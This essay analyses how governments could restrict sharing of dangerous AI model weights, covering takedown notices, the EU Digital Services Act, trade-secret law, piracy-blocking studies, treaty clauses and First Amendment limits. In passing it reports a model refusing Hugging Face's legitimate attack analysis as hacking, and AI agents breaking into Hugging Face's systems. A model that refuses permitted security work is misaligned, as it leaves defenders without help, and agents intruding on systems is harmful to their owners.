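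Copyright is even less useful for stopping the spread of models that their developers publish. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* found that 61.4 percent of the 500 most popular models it examined had permissive licenses, which let anyone pass on copies. The developer of such a model has no copyright claim against people who share it as the license allows, and a government can't send a copyright notice for a work it doesn't own.

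Copyright notices can also remove far more than the sender intends. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. It sent GitHub a notice about one repository, but that repository belonged to a network that included copies of Anthropic's own public code, and GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. TechDefused's *Anthropic accidentally triggered GitHub takedowns* reports that Anthropic then withdrew the notice for all but one repository and 96 copies of it, so about 99 percent of the removals were unintended. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that one developer lost a copy that contained only a proposed edit and no leaked code.

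The notices also failed to contain the leak. Freire recounts that within hours a developer had used AI to translate the whole program into another programming language, and that sites without a central operator kept the original available. People could likewise compress a leaked model and upload the new version under another name.

### The European Union's notice-and-action rules

The EU's Digital Services Act gives governments a better starting point because it covers every kind of illegal content, which it defines as information that breaks EU law or a member country's law. If France made it a crime to distribute a listed model, the model file would become illegal content there without any change to the act.

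Under article 16, every host must let people report illegal content electronically. A host is not liable for a user's file unless it knows that the file is illegal and fails to act quickly. A notice gives the host that knowledge if a careful host could tell from it that the file is illegal without a detailed legal analysis. A host could do so if the model were on a published list, but hardly if the law defined illegal models by their capabilities.

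The host must give the uploader its reasons for a removal, and larger platforms must also offer an appeal. National authorities can name "trusted flaggers," whose notices platforms must handle first. The AI regulator would be an obvious candidate. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

The act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store, which limits how far a member state could make hosts search for listed models. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice allowed courts to order a host to remove identical copies of an unlawful post, and equivalent versions too if the host did not have to assess them independently. Comparing files with a list of hashes would probably satisfy that test, but judging whether an altered model still counts as a listed one might not.

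### Stolen weights

Ordinary theft law applies poorly to copied files because the owner still has the original. In 2009, Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer leaving Goldman Sachs, copied part of the bank's trading software. A federal appeals court overturned his conviction in 2012, partly because the code was not "goods" under the law on transporting stolen property. Anti-hacking law covers breaking into a developer's computers, but not receiving the stolen file later.

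Trade-secret law is better suited to leaked weights. It protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unreleased weights on a guarded server should qualify. The federal crime covers anyone who steals a trade secret, or who receives, buys or possesses one knowing it was stolen. The United States therefore already has a possession offense for some leaked models.

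But the prosecutor must also prove that the accused meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. A buyer who planned to sell access to the model would meet this test, but someone who posted it for free as a protest, or kept it out of curiosity, might not. The separate crime of economic espionage does not require an economic benefit. The accused must instead intend or know that the act will benefit a foreign government or its agent.

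The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how hard economic espionage can be to prove. Prosecutors said Ding had stolen information about the hardware and software that Google uses to train large models, though not weights. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft counts stood, and each carries a maximum sentence of 10 years in prison.

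Ding's actual sentence, imposed four years after the thefts began, was one day short of a year in prison, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. A prosecution this slow may deter other employees, but it can't stop a stolen file from spreading.

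Trade-secret protection also weakens as the file spreads. In 1999, DeCSS, a program that could unlock copy-protected DVDs, appeared online, and the industry sued people who had reposted it. A California appeals court ruled in 2004, in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, that an order against reposting it was unjustified, because hundreds of sites already had the program when the suit began and it was probably no longer secret. The court added that a brief or obscure posting doesn't necessarily destroy a secret. The first few people to receive a leaked model could thus be guilty of trade-secret theft, while someone who downloaded it a month later from a popular site probably would not be. The original thief would still be guilty, because the weights were secret when he took them.

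The developer would have little recourse against hosts. Congress specified that the 2016 law on federal trade-secret lawsuits does not count as an intellectual property law under other statutes, so a site sued under it for storing stolen weights could claim immunity under section 230. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* recommends that companies take complaints about stolen technology to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. But the 2015 *ClearCorrect* ruling would prevent the commission from blocking downloads.

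### MacCarthy's case for banning through hosts

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that the government test both open and closed models and ban those that fail. This is narrower than a single-developer treaty, which would ban outside models whether or not they had failed a test. Copies of banned models are a problem under both proposals.

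MacCarthy thinks people exaggerate the problem, because American law applies to the large download sites and cloud companies. The ban would push the model onto the dark web, where ordinary companies would no longer want it. MacCarthy compares the ban to laws against guns, copyright infringement and child pornography, which governments keep even though some people break them.

MacCarthy quotes a reply from the reporter Tony Peng: "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." Peng thinks a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, while criminals abroad would download the files. Uko, in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, also thinks downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible. Downloading K3 at home would take longer than minutes, but even a few hours is far too little time for a regulator to act.

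Peng is mostly writing about criminal users, and MacCarthy about ordinary companies. MacCarthy hopes that the United States and China will cooperate against offshore hosts, as they already do against child abuse networks. But while both governments consider child abuse a crime, they don't agree that Chinese companies should stop publishing their best models.

### What happened when governments blocked piracy sites

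Copyright infringement is the most useful of MacCarthy's comparisons, because researchers have measured what happens when authorities block or close a site that hosts pirated files.

In 2012, British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay. They added 19 video piracy sites in late 2013 and more than 50 in November 2014. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020), Danaher, Hersh and colleagues studied all three rounds using the browsing records of a panel of British internet users. They compared how behavior changed after each round among heavy users of the blocked sites and among people who had used them little or not at all. If the heavy users' behavior changed more, the blocks were the likely cause.

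Blocking The Pirate Bay alone did not increase the use of legal services. People went to other piracy sites or visited services that hide a user's location. After the 2014 round of blocking, affected users pirated less and used paid legal services 7 to 12 percent more. The 2013 round had similar results. In an earlier analysis of the 2014 round, Danaher, Smith and Telang found that visits to the blocked sites fell by 90 percent, but affected users' total piracy fell by only 22 percent.

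A Dutch study of the block on The Pirate Bay had a similar result. In *Baywatch* (2014), Poort and colleagues surveyed consumers and monitored BitTorrent traffic, and found that the block had no lasting effect on the share of people who downloaded from illegal sources.

Closing a site can work better than blocking it. In January 2012, the US government shut down Megaupload, which stored many pirated films on its own servers. In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) compared two studios' digital film revenue across 12 countries where Megaupload's popularity had varied. They estimated that the shutdown raised revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 percent over the next 18 weeks. The Pirate Bay only pointed to files on its users' computers, so blocking it left the files where they were. Hugging Face is more like Megaupload, since it stores the models it offers.

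But the effect may not last. German police closed kino.to, a popular film-streaming site, in June 2011. *Catch Me If You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) tracked thousands of German internet users and found that kino.to's users cut their piracy by about 30 percent over the next four weeks but increased their use of legal film sites by only 2.5 percent. New piracy sites soon replaced kino.to and left traffic spread over more sites, which would make the next raid harder.

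These studies support MacCarthy on ordinary users, provided that governments act against many sites at once. They are much less reassuring about dangerous users. A 22 percent fall in piracy is worth money to a film studio, but if 22 percent fewer people had a model that can help make a pathogen, most of the danger would remain. Piracy also depends on repeat visits, because viewers want new films every week, whereas someone who wants a particular model has to find it only once.

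### Duties that a statute could impose

The least burdensome duty is to remove a listed model when the regulator sends a notice with its address and hash. The EU already requires hosts to remove terrorist content within one hour of an official order. An hour is reasonable for a newly leaked frontier model on a large site staffed around the clock, while a few days would be enough for an old public model on a university's server. The Claude Code episode suggests that each notice should cover only the copies it lists, even if this takes the regulator longer.

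A second duty would be to check uploads against the list. Hugging Face already computes a hash for each large file, so finding exact copies would cost it almost nothing. Finding altered copies requires fingerprints. Bin Adil and Aamir report a time of two minutes for a model with seven billion weights. At that rate, checking all 2.9 million models on the site would take one machine about 11 years, or 100 machines about 40 days. A large company could afford that, but a volunteer archive perhaps could not. The first pass could also produce thousands of false matches, which reviewers would have to check. Neither method would work on a file that the uploader had encrypted.

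Identity checks would make it easier to find an uploader who ignored the ban. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. A download site could similarly verify people who upload very large models, who are far fewer than those who download them. Thieves could still use a false name or a stolen account, and some honest researchers who publish anonymously would stop publishing.

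Finally, a statute could forbid cloud companies from running listed models. A company that chooses which models it offers could comply easily. A company that rents out bare machines would have to inspect the machines' memory to see which models its customers run, which might expose medical records or trade secrets. It could instead prohibit listed models in its contracts, ask customers who rent large clusters which models they run, and investigate only when it had evidence that a customer had lied.

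A ban on running listed models can also hurt people who are trying to prevent harm. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face asked an American closed model to help analyze the attack, but the model classified the requests as hacking and refused. According to Just Security, Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own systems with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Such a ban would need a quick way to license security teams, preferably before an attack.

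Severe penalties would encourage hosts to delete too much. A host that wrongly keeps a file could face prosecution, while section 230 generally protects one that removes a file in good faith. A careful lawyer would therefore advise deleting anything doubtful, including lawful models that merely resemble a listed one. This pressure would be weaker if slow or careless hosts faced civil fines and only those that knowingly ignored a notice faced criminal charges. A right for uploaders to have a wrongly deleted model restored within a few days would also reduce it.

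### Hosts outside the treaty

Removing a model from Hugging Face does not remove copies from ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese site. Critics at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ask how an American ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up improves and someone later hosts in Europe. If the European country belonged to the treaty, its regulator could order the host to remove the model. Otherwise, the host might not be breaking any law that applies to it.

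A member state could try to extradite the people who run the foreign site. Extradition treaties usually require double criminality, meaning that the act must be a crime in both countries, often with a maximum sentence of at least a year. A non-member country would probably have no such crime, so it would refuse. Many countries also don't extradite their own citizens.

Extradition is slow even between friendly countries whose laws match. The United States charged Kim Dotcom, Megaupload's founder, in January 2012. New Zealand's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Dotcom was eligible for extradition, since New Zealand also punishes the conduct. The justice minister signed the order in August 2024, and Dotcom continued to challenge it in court. Megaupload closed the day Dotcom was arrested, because the American government could seize its web addresses and its servers in Virginia.

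A foreign operator who travels is easier to arrest. In August 2024, French police detained Pavel Durov at an airport near Paris while investigating crimes committed on Telegram, the messaging service he runs from Dubai. Members could also order their internet providers to block foreign sites, as Britain does, and sanctions could discourage companies from dealing with those sites.

China might remove some models for its own reasons. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect it to let companies release basic models freely, review frontier models for security, and keep the most sensitive ones for domestic use. Chinese hosts would then have to keep these from foreigners. But the models China judged safe to publish could still be well above a treaty's limits.

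### Treaty clauses that require states to make something a crime

A single-developer treaty could create double criminality among its members by requiring them all to adopt the same offenses. The closest precedent is the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which has more than 75 parties, including the United States.

Article 6 deals with hacking tools and stolen passwords. It requires states to punish people who make, sell, distribute or possess a program designed or adapted primarily for hacking, if they intend it to be used for hacking. Like Britain's offense on image generators, these rules depend on the tool's purpose, so they don't cover a general-purpose model such as K3. The article exempts authorized security testing.

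Article 9, on sexual abuse images of children, requires states to punish people who offer, distribute, obtain or possess the images, even if they plan no other crime.

The two articles also differ in what states may decline to adopt. Under article 9, a state can opt out of punishing people who obtain or possess the images, but not those who offer or distribute them. Article 6 lets states opt out of everything except the rule against selling or distributing passwords and access codes, so a state could leave even the sale of hacking tools legal. The United States has used this option for tools that damage data or disrupt computers.

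| Clause | Must states punish distribution? | Must they punish possession? |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, article 6 (hacking tools and passwords) | Yes for passwords; they can opt out for tools | Only with intent to hack, and they can opt out |
| Budapest Convention, article 9 (sexual abuse images of children) | Yes | They can opt out |
| Lanzarote Convention, article 20 (the same images) | Yes | Yes, with opt-outs for simulated images and some that older minors keep privately |
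| 1988 UN drug convention, article 3 | Yes | For personal use, only as far as their constitutions and basic legal concepts allow |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (nuclear, chemical and biological weapons) | They must prohibit it | They must prohibit it, with no opt-out |

The Lanzarote Convention is a later Council of Europe treaty on the sexual exploitation of children. Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004, binds every UN member but applies only to individuals and groups acting without a state's authority. The Council could leave out an opt-out because hardly any government wants its citizens to own nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments disagree far more about open-weight models.

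Article 9 would therefore be the easiest pattern for a weights treaty to follow. Every member would have to punish people who knowingly distribute or host a listed model, and each could decide whether to punish someone who only has a copy. A member that chose not to punish possession would usually refuse to extradite someone for it, but it could still extradite uploaders to other members.

The treaty would also have to set a minimum for the penalties. Under the Budapest Convention, a crime is extraditable only if both countries punish it with a maximum of at least one year in prison. If one member punished hosting a listed model only with a fine, a host could move there to avoid extradition to the others.

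## Free-speech limits on banning weights

The First Amendment bars American governments from "abridging the freedom of speech," so a ban on model weights could be unconstitutional if sharing them counts as speech. In that case, a court would weigh the government's purpose against the speech the ban prevents. Otherwise, the government needs only a rational reason, as it would for banning a chemical. In October 2026, Vagle still considered it unclear whether weights are speech. The closest rulings concern ordinary computer code.

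### Court rulings on code

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to license the program or his academic paper about it, as Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein. It held that source code, the text that programmers write and read, was expression when cryptographers used it to explain their ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the case ended before the rehearing, so the ruling is not binding precedent.

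In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption source code online to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score. The government could still regulate what the code does if it had a good enough reason, and the court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the government had one.

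In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the publisher of a hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks DVDs. The Second Circuit said that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech, a message to an ordinary user sometimes is, and code that one programmer shows another generally is. The court still upheld the ban on distributing DeCSS, because the ban targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not the information it conveyed to readers.

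The longest dispute concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns. In 2013, the federal government ordered the company to take the files down, citing export rules. In 2016, the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend that order during the lawsuit, partly because files posted in the meantime would stay online even if the government won. The court did not decide whether the files were speech. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that the company settled with the federal government, but that New Jersey then made it a crime to give such files to people without a gunmaker's license.

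The company's challenge to that law failed in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the Third Circuit rejected the idea that all code is speech and held that whoever claims protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. The court said judges should consider what kind of code it is, who sends it to whom, how they use it, what it is for and what it communicates. The company had not explained what its files contained or how people used them, so the court dismissed the case without deciding whether the files were speech.

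In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Defense Distributed asks the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict with *Junger* and argues that a court should first treat communicative code as speech and consider its function only when judging the government's reasons. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), the justices asked New Jersey for a response in September, and the state filed it on November 25. As of early December, they had not announced whether they would take the case.

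### Whether weights are like source code

Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write the algorithms in Python, teach them in graduate courses and discuss them with one another, whereas no one writes a model's trillions of weights by hand or discusses them individually. Because weights instruct a machine, Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Scher also co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, so he has an interest in courts upholding bans on weights.

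They illustrate the distinction with a skyscraper. Its appearance expresses something, but the government can still regulate its elevator shafts and fire exits. They admit that the comparison is less comfortable for a language model, whose function is to produce language.

Mark and Scher also read *Bernstein* too favorably to their case. They write that the court declined to protect object code, but as the Third Circuit points out, the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence about how people used it. The court in *Corley* even presumed that object code is protected when programmers exchange it. In a revised version, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher write only that the First Amendment may give algorithms or outputs "some degree of protection."

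Rozenshtein reaches the same conclusion about weights. A programmer can read a small model's source code in a minute, but even an expert can't tell what its weights mean without running the model or analyzing it by computer. He also rejects the argument that weights are speech because people learn by studying them, since this reasoning would make every object speech about itself. Borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, he says a padlock isn't speech, even though taking it apart is the best way to learn how it works.

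A harder objection is that weights are scientific data, like a seismograph's readings, and that such data may count as speech even if it isn't expressive. Rozenshtein replies that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, not to describe the world. The Third Circuit drew on similar reasoning about aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products, more like a compass than a book, even though they are full of information.

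### Arguments for protecting weights

Researchers have the best claim under the Third Circuit's test. A scientist who publishes a paper about a model's hidden flaws may attach the weights so that others can check the findings, and the recipients will study the file as well as run it. Rozenshtein mentions a public comment, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, warning that export controls on weights could hinder scientific dialogue. But the test protects particular uses of code, so a scientist's claim wouldn't help a company that runs the same model to answer customer emails.

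Others start from the reader's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. Americans had a right to receive it even if its foreign authors had no speech rights. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) applies this right to AI outputs, whatever their source. In *Intentionally Unintentional*, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue that a model has no intentions, so its outputs aren't speech and users have no speech right to receive them. Mark and Scher take a middle position and would protect the output when a person uses the model as a tool to say something.

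A right to receive a model's outputs doesn't automatically include a right to possess its weights. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on weights might violate users' rights if it prevented them from using a model, but he notes that hundreds of millions of people use models on a company's servers without having the weights. That reply is persuasive while several companies compete. But if a treaty authorized only one developer, that developer alone could offer a frontier model, and it could block discussion of topics that embarrassed the member governments. Mark and Scher describe how DeepSeek's R1 tells users to "talk about something else" when they ask about the Tiananmen Square protests. People who wanted a model without such restrictions might have to run one themselves.

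Weights could also deserve protection as a means of producing speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink newspapers used, though neither paper nor ink is speech. Salib denies that AI outputs are protected speech, but he accepts that the First Amendment applies, though less strictly, to rules on tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers.

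The most ambitious argument is that the model expresses its developer's views. Barthold compares a developer's choice of training data and guardrails to a newspaper's editorial judgment, a protection the Supreme Court extended to social media feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden 2026) argues that Anthropic necessarily expresses values when it trains Claude to follow a written constitution. Paradis (2024) regards language models as pure speech, which would give them the strongest protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* rejects this kind of argument for the weights themselves, reasoning that humans have almost no influence over what the raw numbers might communicate.

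Even if the developer's argument succeeds, it will mostly help American developers. In 2020, the Supreme Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot couldn't challenge a ban on Kimi K3 on free-speech grounds. An American who wanted to download or repost the model would have to bring that challenge.

Rozenshtein, Mark and Scher are probably right that sharing weights is generally not speech. But a court could easily find that a particular researcher or publisher is communicating something by sharing them, or assume so and decide the case on other grounds. Vagle therefore recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not sharing them counts as speech. That seems wise, since clear rules and quick appeals are a small burden compared with having a court strike down the whole law.

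### Publication and prior restraint

If publishing weights is speech, it matters whether the government acts before or after publication. An order that forbids publication in advance is called a prior restraint. American courts distrust such orders more than later punishment because nobody gets to see or judge what the government suppressed. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the Nixon administration stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation to justify such an order.

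One court found a danger of that kind in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive*, a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article, reasoning that free speech would not survive a nuclear war. Then a local newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped its case. No higher court reviewed the order.

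*Progressive* helps the government because it shows that a judge may block the publication of technical information, and that the government can act before the harm occurs. But everyone knew in 1979 what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher noted in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and they saw no clear precedent for blocking publication over speculative risks, even existential ones. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make the danger of hacking much less speculative, but Hugging Face recovered, and a judge who applied Stewart's words strictly might want evidence of far worse harm.

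Licensing is easier to defend than an outright gag. A licensing law lets people publish once an official has approved, and Mark and Scher expect courts to accept one for AI models if it includes the safeguards developed in cases about film censors and parade permits:

- The law must give officials clear standards for granting or refusing a license.
- Officials must decide quickly.
- The applicant must be able to go to court.
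- The government must justify a refusal.

A content-neutral system, which ignores the message, may need fewer of these safeguards. For example, a city can require permits for large park events, whatever they are about, without going to court each time it refuses one.

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have met some of these requirements, since it set a 60-day deadline and allowed appeals. It is less clear that its standards would have met them, because officials could restrict a model simply for being very near the frontier. The problem is worse under a single-developer treaty, because only one body in the world could ever qualify. A prompt decision would not help any other applicant, and a court would probably treat the licensing system as a ban.

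A criminal law that punishes people after they publish is not a prior restraint in the usual sense. If weights are speech, the law would still restrict speech, but the government wouldn't have to meet Stewart's test. After a leak, though, a government would want an immediate court order against anyone about to post the file, and that order would be a classic prior restraint.

Someone who reposted stolen weights might invoke *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), in which the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a teachers' pay dispute, because he had taken no part in the recording. The claim should usually fail because the call, unlike most weights, was plainly speech about a public issue. The Third Circuit distinguished *Bartnicki* from the gun files for much the same reason.

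### Possession at home

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching a man's home for evidence of illegal gambling found three reels of obscene film. The Supreme Court held that the state couldn't punish him merely for having them at home, though it could have punished him for selling them. The Court rejected Georgia's argument that it was protecting people's minds from obscenity, saying that the government has no business controlling a person's private thoughts.

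For a weights law, a footnote in *Stanley* is more useful than the main ruling. In it, the Court said the government could still ban possession of drugs, guns and stolen goods. The Court also gave no opinion on laws against possessing other recorded material, such as defense information that could injure the United States, and suggested that there may be compelling reasons for such laws. So even if a court decided that weights were speech, *Stanley* wouldn't necessarily protect someone who kept a stolen frontier model.

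*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) made an exception for sexual images of children because Ohio was protecting the children in the pictures rather than the viewer's mind. The Court gave three main reasons for allowing the state to punish possession: punishing buyers reduces demand for new abuse, a ban encourages people to destroy images that continue to harm the victims, and abusers use such images to persuade other children to take part. The Court still ordered a new trial for Osborne because the trial judge had not told the jury everything the state had to prove.

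Like Ohio's law, a ban on dangerous weights aims to protect people, in this case those whom a hacker or bomber might hurt. The other reasons for that law are weaker for a free model, because its unused copies harm nobody. The government would have to argue that the danger lies in what the owner might do later. That argument is convincing for a model that can hack into hospitals, but much less so for one that is objectionable only because it was trained without permission.

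*Stanley* also protects less than it seems to. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court refused to extend the ruling to people who distributed obscene material or imported it for their own use. A government could therefore punish downloads and leave existing private copies alone. This would cover the act that spreads the model and give police less reason to search homes.

### Pressure on hosts

A law that punishes hosts can suppress lawful speech even if every file it bans is rightly banned. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for having an obscene book in his shop, because the law didn't require proof that he knew the book's contents. A bookseller who risked jail over any book in his shop would sell only those he had read, and the public would lose access to many lawful books.

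The operator of a site hosting 2.9 million models is in a similar position to a bookseller who cannot read every book in stock. Fairness supports requiring proof that the operator knew about a particular file, and the Constitution may require it too.

Notices from a regulator can also violate the First Amendment. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people and mentioned that it could recommend prosecution. Distributors stopped selling the books, although no court had found them obscene. The Supreme Court held that the commission's system of notices was an unlawful prior restraint. A regulator that "advised" Hugging Face to remove a model would invite the same objection, so each notice should rest on a published listing that a judge can review.

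Blocking can also affect far more than its target. Pennsylvania once required internet providers by law to block sites containing child sexual abuse images. In 2004, a federal judge struck down the law after finding that efforts to block fewer than 400 such sites had also blocked more than a million innocent ones, mostly because many sites shared an address. Models on a download site have separate addresses, so a careful order can avoid this problem, but a fingerprint test with a high error rate could still block many innocent models.

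A case in Minnesota may clarify what AI companies must know before a state can hold them liable. The state's new law on tools that create fake nude pictures lets the attorney general seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows someone to access, download or use one. *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) calls it a strict-liability law, meaning the state needn't prove that the company knew or intended anything. Elon Musk's AI company sued, and an appeals court put the law on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. In September, the trial judge again refused to block the law, finding that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State," according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The Eighth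 Circuit was still reviewing the law in November. Even if it accepts strict liability, the ruling may do little to support a criminal law on weights, because Minnesota's penalties are civil and the harm from fake nude pictures is easier to see.

### A sample ban under intermediate scrutiny

Suppose a Chinese company has just published Model X, and government tests find that it can break into well-defended networks by itself. Congress then makes it a crime to knowingly distribute the weights of Model X or its close derivatives. The law still lets licensed researchers and security teams exchange the weights, and lets anyone publish papers about the model. Under both *Junger* and *Corley*, a court would apply intermediate scrutiny, the test for laws that restrict speech only as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

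The court would begin with Congress's goal. The ban qualifies for intermediate scrutiny if Congress objects to what Model X can do, not to the ideas it expresses. A ban on a model because it repeated Beijing's view of Taiwan would face strict scrutiny, under which the government must have a compelling purpose and restrict no more speech than that purpose requires. Some dangers are harder to classify. Hacking a network is conduct, but instructions for growing a pathogen are text, and Mark and Scher think a court might apply strict scrutiny to a rule about that text.

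They think the government could still win, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train terrorist groups in international law, because even peaceful help could free the groups' resources for violence. They argue that an open model would likewise let dangerous people do more with their resources. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because *Holder* concerned help given directly to particular groups and left independent advocacy alone, whereas someone who posts Model X offers it to everyone and may have no contact with a terrorist.

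Next, the government's interest must be important. Preventing attacks on hospitals and power companies clearly is, but the government must also show that the danger is real. The test results for Model X would help, especially if independent experts could reproduce them. A treaty state that banned every outside model, tested or not, would have less evidence of danger to show the judge. It could argue that the monopoly prevents a dangerous race, but a court might suspect it of protecting the authorized developer from competition.

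Courts often defer to the government on national security. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted the government's concern that China could collect data on about 170 million Americans. TikTok could avoid the ban through a sale, but changing Model X's owner would not make it safer.

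The court would then ask whether the ban restricts substantially more speech than necessary. The sample ban does well on this test because it names one model and exempts research, but the government would still have to explain why it didn't choose a milder measure. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down 35-foot buffer zones around abortion clinics in Massachusetts because the state had not seriously tried narrower measures. For Model X, these might include rules for cloud companies or limits on large clusters. Neither would stop one person with a compressed copy. The government therefore has a reasonable answer if it fears small-scale hacking, but not if it fears only the use of thousands of agents.

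Finally, the ban must leave people other ways to communicate. They could publish Model X's training methods, describe its flaws and share other models. Independent researchers without a license would lose the most, so the court would probably look closely at how easily they could get one.

### When copies have already spread

The hardest part of the government's case is showing that the ban will reduce the danger directly and materially, because thousands of people may have Model X before Congress votes, and the file will still be available on Chinese sites.

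*Corley* suggests that a ban on weights could survive a free-speech challenge even if the weights are already public. DeCSS had spread widely before the studios won their injunction, and the publisher argued that stopping one magazine was pointless. The trial judge rejected this argument because it would encourage people to escape the law by breaking it in large numbers. The Second Circuit upheld the injunction.

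Whether the government can defend a ban should depend on what it hopes to achieve. Suppose 30,000 Americans a month would download Model X and the ban stops 90 percent of them. That prevents 27,000 new copies a month, which is a material reduction. But if ten of those people are planning an attack and nine find the file elsewhere, the ban stops only one attacker. The government could therefore defend the ban as a way to limit careless use, but not as a way to stop determined criminals.

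A ban on stolen weights is easiest to justify in the first hours after the theft, when few copies exist. A year later, it might mainly inconvenience researchers and hobbyists, so a legislature could make the ban on each listed model expire unless the regulator shows, with current evidence, that the ban still reduces the danger.

### Vagueness

A criminal law is void if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it leaves the police free to decide. Defense Distributed argued that New Jersey's law was vague because it covered files that "may be used" to program a printer to make a gun, and one programmer may be able to use a file that is useless to another. The Third Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a yes-or-no question that a jury can decide from the evidence, and that difficulty in proving a fact doesn't make a law vague.

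By that standard, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is probably not vague, even though hardly any owner can check whether a model exceeds it. The number is exact, and the requirement that the accused knew the facts would protect owners who did not know their model was over the limit. A ban on "frontier-scale" or "dangerously capable" models, without further definition, would be much more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, because the police, the developer and the owner could reasonably disagree about what it meant. A list of named models avoids most of the problem if it also defines which derivatives it covers.

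### Proportionality in Europe

Several likely treaty members, including the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 protects the freedom to receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers." In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), a case about a satellite dish, the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 10 also covers the means of sending and receiving information. European judges would therefore probably spend less time than American judges on whether weights are speech.

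Most of the argument would concern justification. The restriction must have a clear basis in law and pursue a legitimate aim, such as national security or preventing crime. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society," meaning that it answers a pressing need and is proportionate to it. The judges consider the penalty as part of the restriction, so they might accept an order to delete Model X but find a prison sentence for a student who kept it disproportionate. An American court applying the First Amendment mostly asks whether the government may forbid the act at all, and considers the length of the sentence separately.

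In the 1980s, the British government obtained court orders to stop newspapers from printing extracts from *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), the European court accepted the orders for the period before the book came out in the United States, but held that continuing them afterward violated article 10 because the information was no longer secret.

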